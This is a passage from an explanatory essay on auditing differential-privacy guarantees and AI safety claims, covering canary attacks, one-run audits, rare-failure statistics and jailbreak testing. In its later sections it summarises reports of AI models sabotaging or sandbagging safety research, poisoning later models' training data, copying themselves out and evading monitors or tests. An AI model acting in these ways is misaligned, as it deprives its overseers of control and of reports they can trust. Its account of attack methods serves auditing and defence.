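Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number. For most pairs of neighbouring datasets, this makes the divisor identical and removes the problem. But sometimes the extra record increases the rounded number by one. With q at 1%, going from 59,999 records to 60,000 raises the divisor from 599 to 600, a change of one part in 600, whereas the unrounded divisor would have changed by one part in 60,000. Cebere and colleagues suggest that libraries either ask users to declare the dataset size as public or use some of the privacy allowance for a noisy estimate of it.

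### When an attack was enough

In most of these cases, the theorem was correct for the algorithm it described, but the program ran a different algorithm. In Apple's case, however, the software followed its settings as far as Tang and colleagues could tell, and the fault was that users could not see those settings.

Auditors found most of the mismatches by reading, but an attack on the finished models was enough to refute the backpropagation-clipping guarantee, though the error there was enormous. An attack exposes a violation only if the lower bound it establishes on ε exceeds the claimed value. When the true ε is twice the claimed one, as it can be in MOSTLY AI's software, that bound has to be more than half the true ε. In the shuffling test on clothing pictures, the strongest attacker showed that ε was at least 4.06, but the ordinary attacker, whose bound stayed below 1, missed the fourfold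 violation.

Auditors can detect some faults in the output with very little effort. When Synthcity's formula gives zero noise, repeating the calculation on the same data gives the same answer every time. Cebere and colleagues also fed the libraries records containing infinite or undefined values. Many programs crashed or passed an undefined value through to the result, so an observer could tell that such a record was present. Google's library was the only one they tested that consistently handled these inputs properly.

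Reading the code can reveal a discrepancy without showing whether it matters. Researchers knew about shuffling for eight years and mostly treated it as negligible, until Chua and colleagues calculated its effect and Annamalai and colleagues measured it. Researchers still disagree about when the Opacus division matters. The original bug report described an audited ε of about 2.5 against a stated 1.2 on small datasets, and no gap on large ones. Wang and colleagues reply that the guarantee can fail for some large datasets as well.

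Reading code may also be less effective than the record suggests, because of which systems auditors have examined. Nearly all of this software was open source, and Apple's ran on computers that the auditors controlled. There is no comparable list of the faults that attacks have missed in systems that outsiders can only query.

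## Why passing an audit does not prove compliance

Tramèr and colleagues refuted the backpropagation-clipping guarantee with only one pair of datasets and one attack. No such test could have confirmed the guarantee, because it covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, every set of outputs and every attack. If their canary had failed to expose a leak, the code would still have been adding 1/4,096 of the noise it needed, and Tramèr and colleagues say that such a failure "would not have confirmed the model's privacy".

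An auditor can prove a claim about every case by checking every case, but here there are far too many to check. An MNIST image has 784 pixels in 256 shades of grey, so there are about 10^1,888 possible images to insert, and Tramèr and colleagues tried 25. Training more models on the two chosen datasets doesn't help, because the confidence limits account only for the randomness of that training and don't cover any other dataset.

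### What black-box testing can verify

*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) examines how much testing is needed to verify a privacy guarantee. A tester runs a program on databases of her choice and sees only the outputs. She must accept a program that meets the guarantee and reject one that violates it by more than a set margin, and she may be wrong up to a third of the time.

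Even by this lenient standard, no finite number of queries can verify a guarantee with δ = 0, because the outputs that violate it may be too rare to appear in the test. Suppose a program has two possible outputs, one of which appears once in a billion runs on either of two neighbouring databases. Its ε is 0. A second program is identical, except that on one of the databases the rare output appears only once in a trillion runs. That output is a thousand times as likely with one database as with the other, so ε is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A tester who runs both programs a million times on each database will almost certainly see only the common output, and so be unable to tell the programs apart. If she does more runs, the same problem arises with a program whose rare output is even rarer.

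When δ is positive, the tester can ignore very rare outputs, which makes verification possible in principle. But the number of queries per database grows with 1/α², where α is the excess over δ that the tester is willing to overlook. If α is much larger than δ, the tester has not really checked δ. Gilbert and McMillan take 10⁻⁸ as a typical δ, and an α that small requires on the order of 10¹⁶ queries. The backpropagation-clipping code has a δ of 10⁻⁵, which would require about 10¹⁰ queries, and each query means training a model. Tramèr and colleagues trained two models a minute on one graphics processor. At that speed, the queries would take about 9,500 years. The number of queries also grows almost in proportion to the number of different outputs a program can produce, which is extremely large for a neural network.

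Gilbert and McMillan also prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it, because any tester can be used as an attack. Suppose an attacker has some outputs and wants to know whether they came from database D or from D′, the neighbouring database on which the program leaks most. She runs the program on D and gives the tester both batches, as if they were the program's outputs on two different databases. If the original outputs came from D, the batches look alike and the tester accepts. If they came from D′, the tester rejects. So if 1,000 queries are enough to catch a violation, 1,000 outputs are enough to tell the databases apart. A program that slightly violates a strong guarantee still reveals very little per output, so the tester needs a great many outputs to catch it.

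The owner can make verification easier by supplying a full description of the program's output probabilities, which the tester doesn't have to trust. She calculates whether the described program is private, then samples the real one to see whether it matches. With a million possible outputs, this reduces the part of the sample count that depends on the number of outputs from about a million to about a thousand, although the dependence on 1/α² remains. It also makes guarantees with δ = 0 verifiable, provided that no output is very rare. A partial description may be worthless. For example, knowing the average output for each database does not help verify a guarantee with δ = 0.

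Alternatively, the tester can settle for a weaker guarantee that may fail on a small fraction of databases as well as on rare outputs. She can then sample databases at random, if she knows how real data are distributed. The amount of testing is manageable unless the allowed fraction of databases or outputs is extremely small, but the guarantee may not protect a person with an unusual record.

These worst-case results allow for an owner who hides a leak where testers are least likely to look. Most known faults in privacy software were much easier to find. The results also don't apply to someone who can read the source code. Formal verification tools can prove that a program satisfies the definition, but Cebere and colleagues note that few developers use them, partly because the tools require specialised programming languages.

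### The rule of three

Many safety claims about AI systems allow for some failures, provided they are rare. Suppose an auditor runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life, but the upper limits on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

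For an AI system with 100 million uses a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Upper limit on failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true number could be zero in every row. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits as cautious estimates can distort later calculations. For instance, if two systems are equally safe, the one with fewer tests will look more dangerous.

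The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thorough its detection methods were. If an auditor notices only half of the failures, 10,000 trials with no observed failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

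Language models do have failures this rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, safety-trained open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, so false alarms could inflate these figures. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm over 10,000 answers. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, since a false alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 would by itself have flagged more than 17.9% of requests.

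Auditors can measure rare failures without running millions of trials. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each one to correct for the change. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the method requires the model's weights, and it works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original.

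*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The method needs only the model's answers, in some cases to only 200 queries. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent 1 in 10,000 of the original distribution. However, the prompts are strings of words chosen by a mathematical formula, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

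Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations reveal little about how often a model will misbehave after release, because they cover too few situations, are unrepresentative and are easy to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the company's alternative of testing a new model in realistic conversations. This makes the measured rates of misbehaviour more relevant, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it still cannot measure sufficiently rare events.

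### What aircraft software engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that software have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, which is over a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

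Butler and Finelli then examined two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, fixing bugs reduced the rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in several billion hours. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. If the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal any. Experiments can therefore disprove independence but cannot confirm it at this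 level of reliability. Butler and Finelli write that "negative results are possible, but never positive results". AI developers who use several safeguards face the same difficulty. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000, the pair will miss one in a million only if the misses are independent, and a single jailbreak may well defeat both.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using Bayesian statistics. If an assessor knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about even. By the same calculation, an AI system with 10,000 clean trials has about even odds of failing at least once in its next 10,000 uses, which would take less than nine seconds at 100 million uses a day. These odds depend on how the assessor represents knowing nothing else, and Winkler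 and colleagues note that different representations can lead to conflicting advice.

Testing is more practical when the requirement is less extreme or the trials are quick. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would need about 16 months to check a program that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. Auditors can run millions of short chatbot exchanges in parallel, although a person or an automated grader still has to judge the answers. Tests of agents that work on a task for a day or more are much harder to repeat at that scale.

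### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The rule of three bounds the failure rate in real use only if the trials are a representative sample of that use. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. An auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly find nothing, and will correctly conclude that the failure rate on random prompts is below 3 in 10,000. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Once she finds one that works, she can reuse and share it, so the safeguards' failure rate against attackers could approach 100%.

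Auditors can search for such prompts themselves, which is known as red teaming. But the more a red team concentrates on prompts likely to succeed, the less useful its success rate is for estimating the failure rate in ordinary use. If the red team finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply, because its prompts were not a random sample of what attackers might try. The result then depends on how good the red team was at searching.

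Inputs in use can also differ from test inputs when nobody is attacking the model. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests and common in use. If the condition holds in one test in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that it never occurs in 10,000 tests. Srivastava proves that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk in use when the expected number of occurrences in testing is this small.

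### What a pass is worth

A pass is still evidence of compliance. Its strength depends on the audit's power, the probability that the audit detects a given kind of violation if one exists.

Suppose 20 systems out of 100 violate their guarantee, and the audit never raises a false alarm. With a power of 80%, it catches 16 of the 20 and passes the other 4, along with the 80 sound systems. Of the 84 that pass, 4 are in violation, or 4.8%. With a power of 20%, it passes 16 of the violators, and 16 out of 96 is 16.7%. In general, Bayes' rule gives

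P(violation | pass) = prior × (1 − power) / [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior)]

where the prior is the probability of a violation before the audit. The right prior may be much higher than 20%. Cebere and colleagues found faults in 8 of the 12 privacy libraries they examined, and if that were typical, the prior would be 67%:

| Power of the audit | Chance of a violation after a pass (prior 20%) | Chance of a violation after a pass (prior 67%) |
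|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 67% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 62% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 2% |

Passing a second audit is further evidence of compliance only if that audit could catch what the first one missed. If the prior chance of a violation is 20% and each audit has an 80% chance of detecting one, passing two independent audits reduces the chance of a violation to about 1%. If the second auditor repeats the first one's attack, she will probably miss the same flaws, and the chance will stay close to the 4.8% that remained after the first audit.

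Sometimes an audit has zero power to detect a violation. An audit with 500 models on each dataset cannot establish an ε above 4.54, so if the developer claims ε = 5, any program will pass. More often, the power is unknown and depends on the fault. For example, the standard attack on private training missed the fourfold violation that shuffling caused.

The more power an audit has, therefore, the stronger the evidence a pass provides. Someone has to measure that power, for example by planting known flaws and counting how many the auditors find. If auditors report a pass without estimating the audit's power, readers cannot tell whether the top or bottom row of the table applies.

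### Failed refutations in science

Scientific theories also rest on failed attempts to refute them. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no number of observations can prove a universal law, yet engineers rightly rely on Newton's mechanics to build bridges. This argument might therefore seem too strong, because it would also count against relying on well-tested scientific theories.

Failed attempts to refute a claim can justify great confidence in it, but in science, as in auditing, this depends on how likely those attempts were to expose an error. Generations of physicists tested Newton's mechanics in many different ways, and anyone who overturned it would have become famous. It was still wrong about objects moving at close to the speed of light, and the early tests had almost no chance of revealing this. A single audit before a product launch is a much weaker test than those generations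 of experiments.

A good theory also gives reasons to expect that untested cases will be like the tested ones, as the proof does in differential privacy. Butler and Finelli accept such an argument for hardware. They consider it reasonable to assume that electrically isolated processors fail independently, because physical laws govern how they wear out, even though nobody can test this at the level required. They reject the same assumption for software, because design errors come from human reasoning. Language models provide even less basis for assuming that untested cases will be like the tested ones. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good result on one wording is weak evidence about another.

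## Tightness: how close an audit's bound comes to the truth

The audit of the backpropagation-clipping code refuted the claimed ε, but it left the true value anywhere between 2.79 and more than 10,000.

The tightness of an audit is how close its lower bound comes to the true value. Auditors rarely know the true value, so they usually can't measure tightness directly. But if a correct proof gives an upper bound, the audit can be off by no more than the distance between the two bounds. If an audit gives a lower bound of 1.9 for ε in a program with a proved ε of 2, it is off by at most 0.1. If the lower bound is only 0.2, the attack may have been weak, or the program may leak much less than the proof allows.

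### How the gap closed

For DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, the upper bound came down first. Adding up the privacy losses of all the training steps gives an ε far above 10,000 for an accurate neural network, according to *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021). In 2016 Abadi and colleagues proved values below 10 for the same algorithm by using a better calculation. A lower bound limits how much further such improvements can go, because no correct proof can give an upper bound below it.

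Early attacks were too weak to give tight bounds. Jagielski and colleagues tried a standard backdoor attack, which adds a pattern to the corner of some training images and gives them a wrong label. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it gave a lower bound of at most 0.11 even when the program added no noise and so had no finite ε. The attack relied on records with large gradients, which DP-SGD clips. Jagielski and colleagues instead designed records that push the model in the direction where it varies least from run to run, so that even a small push stands out. Their bounds were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods and within about a factor of ten of the proved ε.

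To explain the rest of the gap, Nasr and colleagues varied the attacker's powers against models trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a proved ε of 2. The weakest attacker saw only the finished model's predictions. The strongest could do everything the proof allows, including choosing the whole dataset, replacing the canary's gradient with one of her own and seeing every intermediate version of the model. The strongest attacker's lower bound matched the proved value, while the weakest attacker's fell well short. Nobody can therefore prove a smaller ε for DP-SGD without assuming that the attacker lacks some of these powers.

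That match depended on an artificial dataset. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes audits that are nearly tight on ordinary datasets if the auditor sees every update to the model. These audits required two training runs instead of thousands. Each training step adds fresh noise, so a single run gives the auditor many separate chances to look for the canary. She can then calculate the total leakage from the leakage per step. The audits also found bugs that earlier ones had missed.

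An outsider usually sees only the final model. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) got much closer to the proved value with this level of access by crafting the worst starting weights they could. They could do this because the proof holds for any starting weights, though earlier auditors had usually used random or fixed ones.

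Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, went further and designed the loss function, which the proof also leaves open. His model has a single weight. At each step, the loss function computes how strongly the latest noisy update suggests that the canary is present. It adds this evidence to a running total in the weight's higher digits, where the noise doesn't reach, so the final weight holds the evidence from every step. Because clipping limits how much each record can contribute, the design spreads the running total over a dataset of ten billion zeros. The neighbouring dataset has the same zeros plus a single 1.

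| Audit | What the attacker can do | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Insert records, see the final model | Various | Within about a factor of 10 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Everything the proof allows | 2 | About 2 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 1,000 MNIST images | Choose starting weights, see the final model | 10 | 7.21 |
| The same, all of MNIST | The same | 10 | 6.48 |
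| The same, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | The same | 10 | 6.95 |
| The same, all of CIFAR-10 | The same | 10 | 4.96 |
| Annamalai | Choose the loss function, see the final model | 1, 2, 4 and 10 | About the same |

Since ε is an exponent, these gaps are larger than they look. A measured ε of 7.21 is 72% of the proved value of 10, but it corresponds to a multiplier of about 1,350 instead of about 22,000. In the last row, some estimates were slightly above the proved ε. This isn't evidence of a violation, because Annamalai did not compute confidence limits.

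### What the assumptions cost

An audit that uses these powers is still a fair test of the guarantee, because the proof allows for all of them. They matter much more to someone who wants to know how much a real model reveals about real people. The proof treats intermediate models as public mainly because researchers know how to add up the privacy losses of single steps but don't know how to analyse the final model of a deep network directly. Most developers release only the final model. Most attackers can at best insert a record into the training data, and can't choose its gradient. Federated learning is an exception, because many devices train a shared model by sending in their own updates, and a malicious participant can submit any gradient.

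Small datasets are another concession. Going from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to the full training set reduced the bound from 6.95 to 4.96. Nobody would use Annamalai's loss function to train a useful model, either. His result rules out a general theorem that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy. But researchers have proved such theorems for some simple kinds of loss function, and one may yet exist for the kinds used in deep learning.

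### Auditing with a single training run

Even two training runs may be too many for a large model, especially if the auditor wants to check the actual run that produced it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single run instead of many runs.

The auditor prepares, say, 5,000 canaries and flips a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. The developer trains the model once on the ordinary data and the chosen canaries. The auditor then scores each canary. If she sees only the final model, the score is how much the loss on that canary fell during training. If she sees every update, the score is how closely the updates line up with the canary's gradient. She guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not. She abstains on the rest, where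 her guesses would be almost random.

The number of correct guesses gives the bound. Before training, each canary has a 50% chance of being in the data. With δ at zero, differential privacy says that the trained model can be at most e^ε times as likely under one answer as under the other. By Bayes' rule, a guess is therefore right with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

This is 75% for an ε of 1.1 and 98.2% for an ε of 4. The limit applies to each canary even if the auditor already knows the answers for the others, so she can treat her guesses as if they were independent flips of a biased coin. If she makes 100 guesses and 90 are right, the lower bound on ε with 95% confidence is about 1.6. (A positive δ makes it slightly lower.)

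The auditor needs a separate coin flip for each canary, because including all 5,000 or none would test the guarantee for a group of 5,000 records, which is 5,000 times weaker than the guarantee for one. Other researchers had already tried attacking many records in the same run, but they had no proof that their bounds were valid, since the guesses were not independent.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training examples. The auditor could see every update and choose the canaries' gradients.

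| Proved ε | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

At ε = 8 the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result each time, so the actual confidence level is somewhat lower than the stated 95%.

The table also shows which bugs such an audit would catch. Suppose a bug doubles a program's true ε, and the attack works as well on the faulty program as on a correct one with the same ε. If the developer claims 1 and the truth is 2, the audit gives about 1.2 and exposes the violation. If the developer claims 4 and the truth is 8, the audit gives about 3.5, so the program passes.

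### Why one run falls short

Part of the shortfall would occur even without a neural network. Steinke and colleagues simulated a program that adds separate Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each of 100,000 coin flips. The exact ε is 4.38 at a δ of 10⁻⁵, but the best lower bound they could get was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. That 95.3% accuracy corresponds to an ε of only about 3.0 before allowing for chance. The exact ε depends on rare, highly revealing outputs, whereas the audit averages over all the guesses the auditor chose to make. The method also has to allow for programs that occasionally expose many canaries at once, which makes δ count hundreds of times more than it otherwise would.

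Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify exactly what a one-run audit can miss. They use three toy programs, none of which has a finite ε:

- One publishes a single record, chosen at random. The auditor is certain about that record but knows nothing about the rest, and she can't get a strong bound from one good guess.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If the probability is 1%, a single run will almost always look harmless, and the auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%.
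- The last publishes only whether the number of 1s in the data is odd or even. An attacker who knows every other record can work out the last one. The auditor has randomised all of them, so she can do no better than chance.

Keinan and colleagues prove that these three effects account for the whole gap between the best possible accuracy in a one-run audit and the accuracy that the true ε would allow. In a conventional audit with many runs, however, the bound approaches the true ε for any algorithm if the auditor picks the best pair of datasets and trains enough models.

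Interference, the last of these effects, is particularly important in DP-SGD because each step adds together the gradients of many canaries. Auditors can avoid it by giving each canary a gradient that is zero everywhere except at one weight of its own, but then they can't use more canaries than the model has weights. Keinan and colleagues audited a simulated training run with 1,000 weights and a proved ε of 2, making 100 guesses each time. The average bound was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight, since the extra canaries gave the auditor more confident guesses to choose from. Some of the shortfall comes from the small number of guesses. Even an auditor who got 88 out of 100 right, about the most that ε = 2 allows on average, would get a bound of only about 1.5.

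They also propose telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, so she can subtract the effect of the canaries she already knows about. In a simplified test with a single training step, this raised the bounds, and adding canaries no longer weakened them.

Better statistics can give a tighter bound from the same guesses. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) treats each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel, the training run. Its results are tight for several standard algorithms, but only if the guesses are independent, which they generally aren't when all the canaries share a run. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction. Its method uses an algorithm's full trade-off between false positives and false negatives, where Steinke and colleagues used only ε and δ. It also accounts for the auditor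 releasing only her most confident guesses, which should be more accurate than average. With enough canaries, the method closes the gap between the bound and the truth for Gaussian noise. It also gave higher bounds than two earlier one-run methods in audits of DP-SGD.

However, this method requires the auditor to assume the shape of the trade-off, for example that it is the one Gaussian noise produces. A program with a bug may not have that shape, in which case the reported ε may not be a valid lower bound. The method also can't improve the guesses themselves, so it would find nothing in the program that publishes only odd or even.

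### Language models

Auditors most need one-run methods for language models, because training a large one even once is so expensive, but language models are also hard to audit this way. Adding more ordinary training data made the bounds much looser when Steinke and colleagues restricted their auditor to inserting real images and seeing the final model, but not when the auditor could choose gradients and see every update. Language model developers train on an enormous amount of ordinary text and usually show outsiders only the final model, so an outside auditor is usually in the weaker of these two positions. Using more canaries doesn't necessarily help, because a model can memorise only so many.

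The choice of canary can make up some of the difference. In Aketi and colleagues' audit of synthetic text, canaries made of random strings roughly doubled the bound, but that bound may overstate the risk to people who write ordinary text.

Some researchers have relied on the gap. Carlini and colleagues argued, with some evidence, that a language model trained with an ε of 100,000 might be safe in practice. Such a weak guarantee rules out almost nothing, so the argument depends entirely on attacks having had little success. Nasr and colleagues say this reasoning is common among developers because weaker guarantees allow more accurate models.

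### A weak attack or a loose proof

A low bound alone can't show whether such developers are right. Steinke and colleagues say their results with the final model may be loose because the proof greatly overstates what an attacker can learn from that model, or because better attacks exist but haven't been found.

One way to tell whether a gap comes from the audit or the proof is to run the attack on a program whose true ε is known. The backdoor attack found only 0.11 in a program without noise, where the true ε is infinite, so the weakness was clearly in the attack. The exact ε can also be calculated for the 100,000 coin flips hidden by Gaussian noise, so Xiang and colleagues could conclude that the gap came from the audit. They then tried to improve the statistics rather than the proof.

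Auditors can also strengthen the attacker until the gap closes, as Nasr and colleagues did. Their strongest attacker reached the proved ε, so no proof could give a lower ε for an attacker with all those powers. The low bounds for weaker attackers are harder to interpret, because they might reflect either real protection from hiding the intermediate models or just poor attacks on the final one. Audits of the final model kept falling short in the years that followed, and many researchers took this as a sign that a better proof was possible. Annamalai's loss function showed that no such proof can cover every loss function. When every training step uses the whole dataset, audits of the final model have also come close to the proved ε with ordinary loss functions. The question is still open for random batches, which most developers use.

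Researchers can also narrow the gap by improving the proof. If they prove a lower upper bound for the same algorithm, as when the bound fell from over 10,000 to under 10, they show that part of the gap came from the earlier proof and not from leakage.

### When there is no proved ceiling

All of these methods need a correct upper bound or a test case whose true value is known. Most AI safety claims have no proved upper bound, so nobody can directly measure how tight an audit of them is. For example, a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may only mean that the testers put too little effort into elicitation (bringing out the model's best performance).

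An auditor can still strengthen her attacks and see whether the results keep getting worse. If they level off, she may have reached the limit of the system or only the limit of her own methods. Before 2020, published attacks on DP-SGD had found very little leakage, and Jagielski and colleagues then raised the measured leakage about tenfold. Privacy researchers had a reason to keep looking because the proved ε was much higher than any leakage the attacks had found. An auditor of AI safeguards has no proved bound that could show her attacks are weak.

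## What a safety claim must say before it can be tested

Tramèr and colleagues could refute the backpropagation-clipping guarantee because it was specific enough for a measurement to contradict it. When a developer says that a risk is "low", an auditor has much less to test, however good her attacks are.

### Number, unit, adversary and range

A differential privacy guarantee specifies a limit on privacy loss (ε), the unit of data protected, the adversary and the range of cases covered. The guarantee for the backpropagation-clipping code was an ε of 0.21 for adding or removing one record, against any attacker and for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

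If any of these had been missing, Stevens and colleagues could have disputed the refutation by arguing that 2.79 is still a small number, that their guarantee covered something other than a single record, that no real attacker would know the rest of the data, or that a mislabeled digit with a checkerboard in its corner was too odd to count.

Most AI safety claims include no numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it changed the misalignment rating to "low". Outsiders could not have worked out from the earlier ratings how much further the risk had to rise before the wording changed. The February report gives a rough figure for the size of the harm, prioritizing sabotage that could raise the chance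 of a global catastrophe by half or more, but it doesn't define "very low" as a probability that anyone could compare with a measurement.

The unit matters as much for AI as for privacy. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of one in a million, and its system handles 100 million requests a day. The claim allows 100 failures a day if the rate is per request, but only two if it is per conversation and conversations average fifty requests. Ratings of catastrophic risk must also specify what is being rated. Anthropic assesses its activities as a whole, not one model at a time. It considers both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A company that is one of many could rate low by the first measure and high by the second.

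Claims about weapons come closest to specifying an adversary. Anthropic's February report distinguishes individuals or small groups with limited resources from groups with moderate resources, such as teams with expert backing. A tester would still need to know how much time and money each has. For claims about misalignment, the adversary is the model itself, and its ability to deceive testers is one of the things in dispute.

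Few AI developers could honestly promise anything about every case, but developers can state which models, users and channels a safety claim covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes chats that such a claim could leave out. Anthropic had deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons since May 2025, but it did not run the classifiers on its contractors' chats until April 2026. An auditor who tested only the public product during those eleven months could have found the classifiers working perfectly.

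### Turning "our safeguards resist misuse" into a test

As it stands, no result could refute "our safeguards resist misuse". If an auditor gets past the safeguards, the developer can reply that they resist most attempts, or that what she obtained was not very harmful. Here is one version that a test could refute:

*When a person without specialist training, with ten hours, $500 and any help she can get from other AI models, attempts a task drawn at random from a sealed list of 200 harmful tasks, using the public product, she gets a usable answer at most 2% of the time.*

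The task list has to exist before testing starts, and the developer must not see it, or the developer could train the model to refuse those 200 tasks and little else. The budget has to include everything that makes an attack easier, such as spare accounts for when the developer bans one. The success criterion also has to be fixed in advance, or the two sides will argue afterwards about whether a vague or partly wrong answer counts. For example, the criterion might require two experts to agree that the answer is correct and complete enough to carry out the task.

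Suppose the auditor recruits 300 people and gives each one task. If the true rate were exactly 2%, she would expect six successes, and the chance of eleven or more would be about 4%. The binomial distribution gives three possible verdicts at 95% confidence:

| Successes in 300 attempts | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The true rate is below 2% |
| 2 to 10 | Undecided |
| 11 or more | The true rate is above 2%, so the claim is false |

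The middle row covers a wide range of results. Ten successes is a rate of 3.3%, well over the claimed limit, but it could still be bad luck. The test refutes the claim about 89% of the time if the true rate is 5%, but only about 29% of the time if the true rate is 3%. More recruits would narrow the middle row, but 300 people working ten hours each already takes 3,000 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's working time. Even a perfect system will usually end up in the middle row if the experts wrongly credit one failed attempt in a hundred, because it will average three false successes.

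Each recruit works alone on a single task, because otherwise one good jailbreak could produce dozens of successes and the attempts would not be independent. But real attackers share jailbreaks, so a 2% success rate among isolated recruits may be a poor measure of the risk once a working method is public. To claim protection against shared methods, a developer could say that nobody with this budget will find a single method that works on most of the list. Finding one such method would refute the claim, but, as with a privacy guarantee, failed attempts could not confirm it.

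The precise version is much narrower than "our safeguards resist misuse". It leaves out experts, people with larger budgets and anyone who steals the model's weights and runs it without safeguards. Developers may prefer the vaguer claim for self-serving reasons, but also for the respectable reason that it addresses what people worry about.

### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the period up to July 15. Its section on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. The worry is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including holding back effort on safety research, putting hidden flaws into code, poisoning the training data of later models and copying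 itself to outside computers.

The argument divides naturally occurring misalignment into types. Known misalignment is bad behaviour that Anthropic has already seen. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means that it would appear in many situations, or context-dependent, which means that it would appear only in particular ones. For each type, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do and whether the company would stop it in time. Anthropic makes eight claims, which the table gives in shortened form:

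| Claim | What a test could reach | What stays a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Whether a model can get past monitors when told to try | Whether it did its best |
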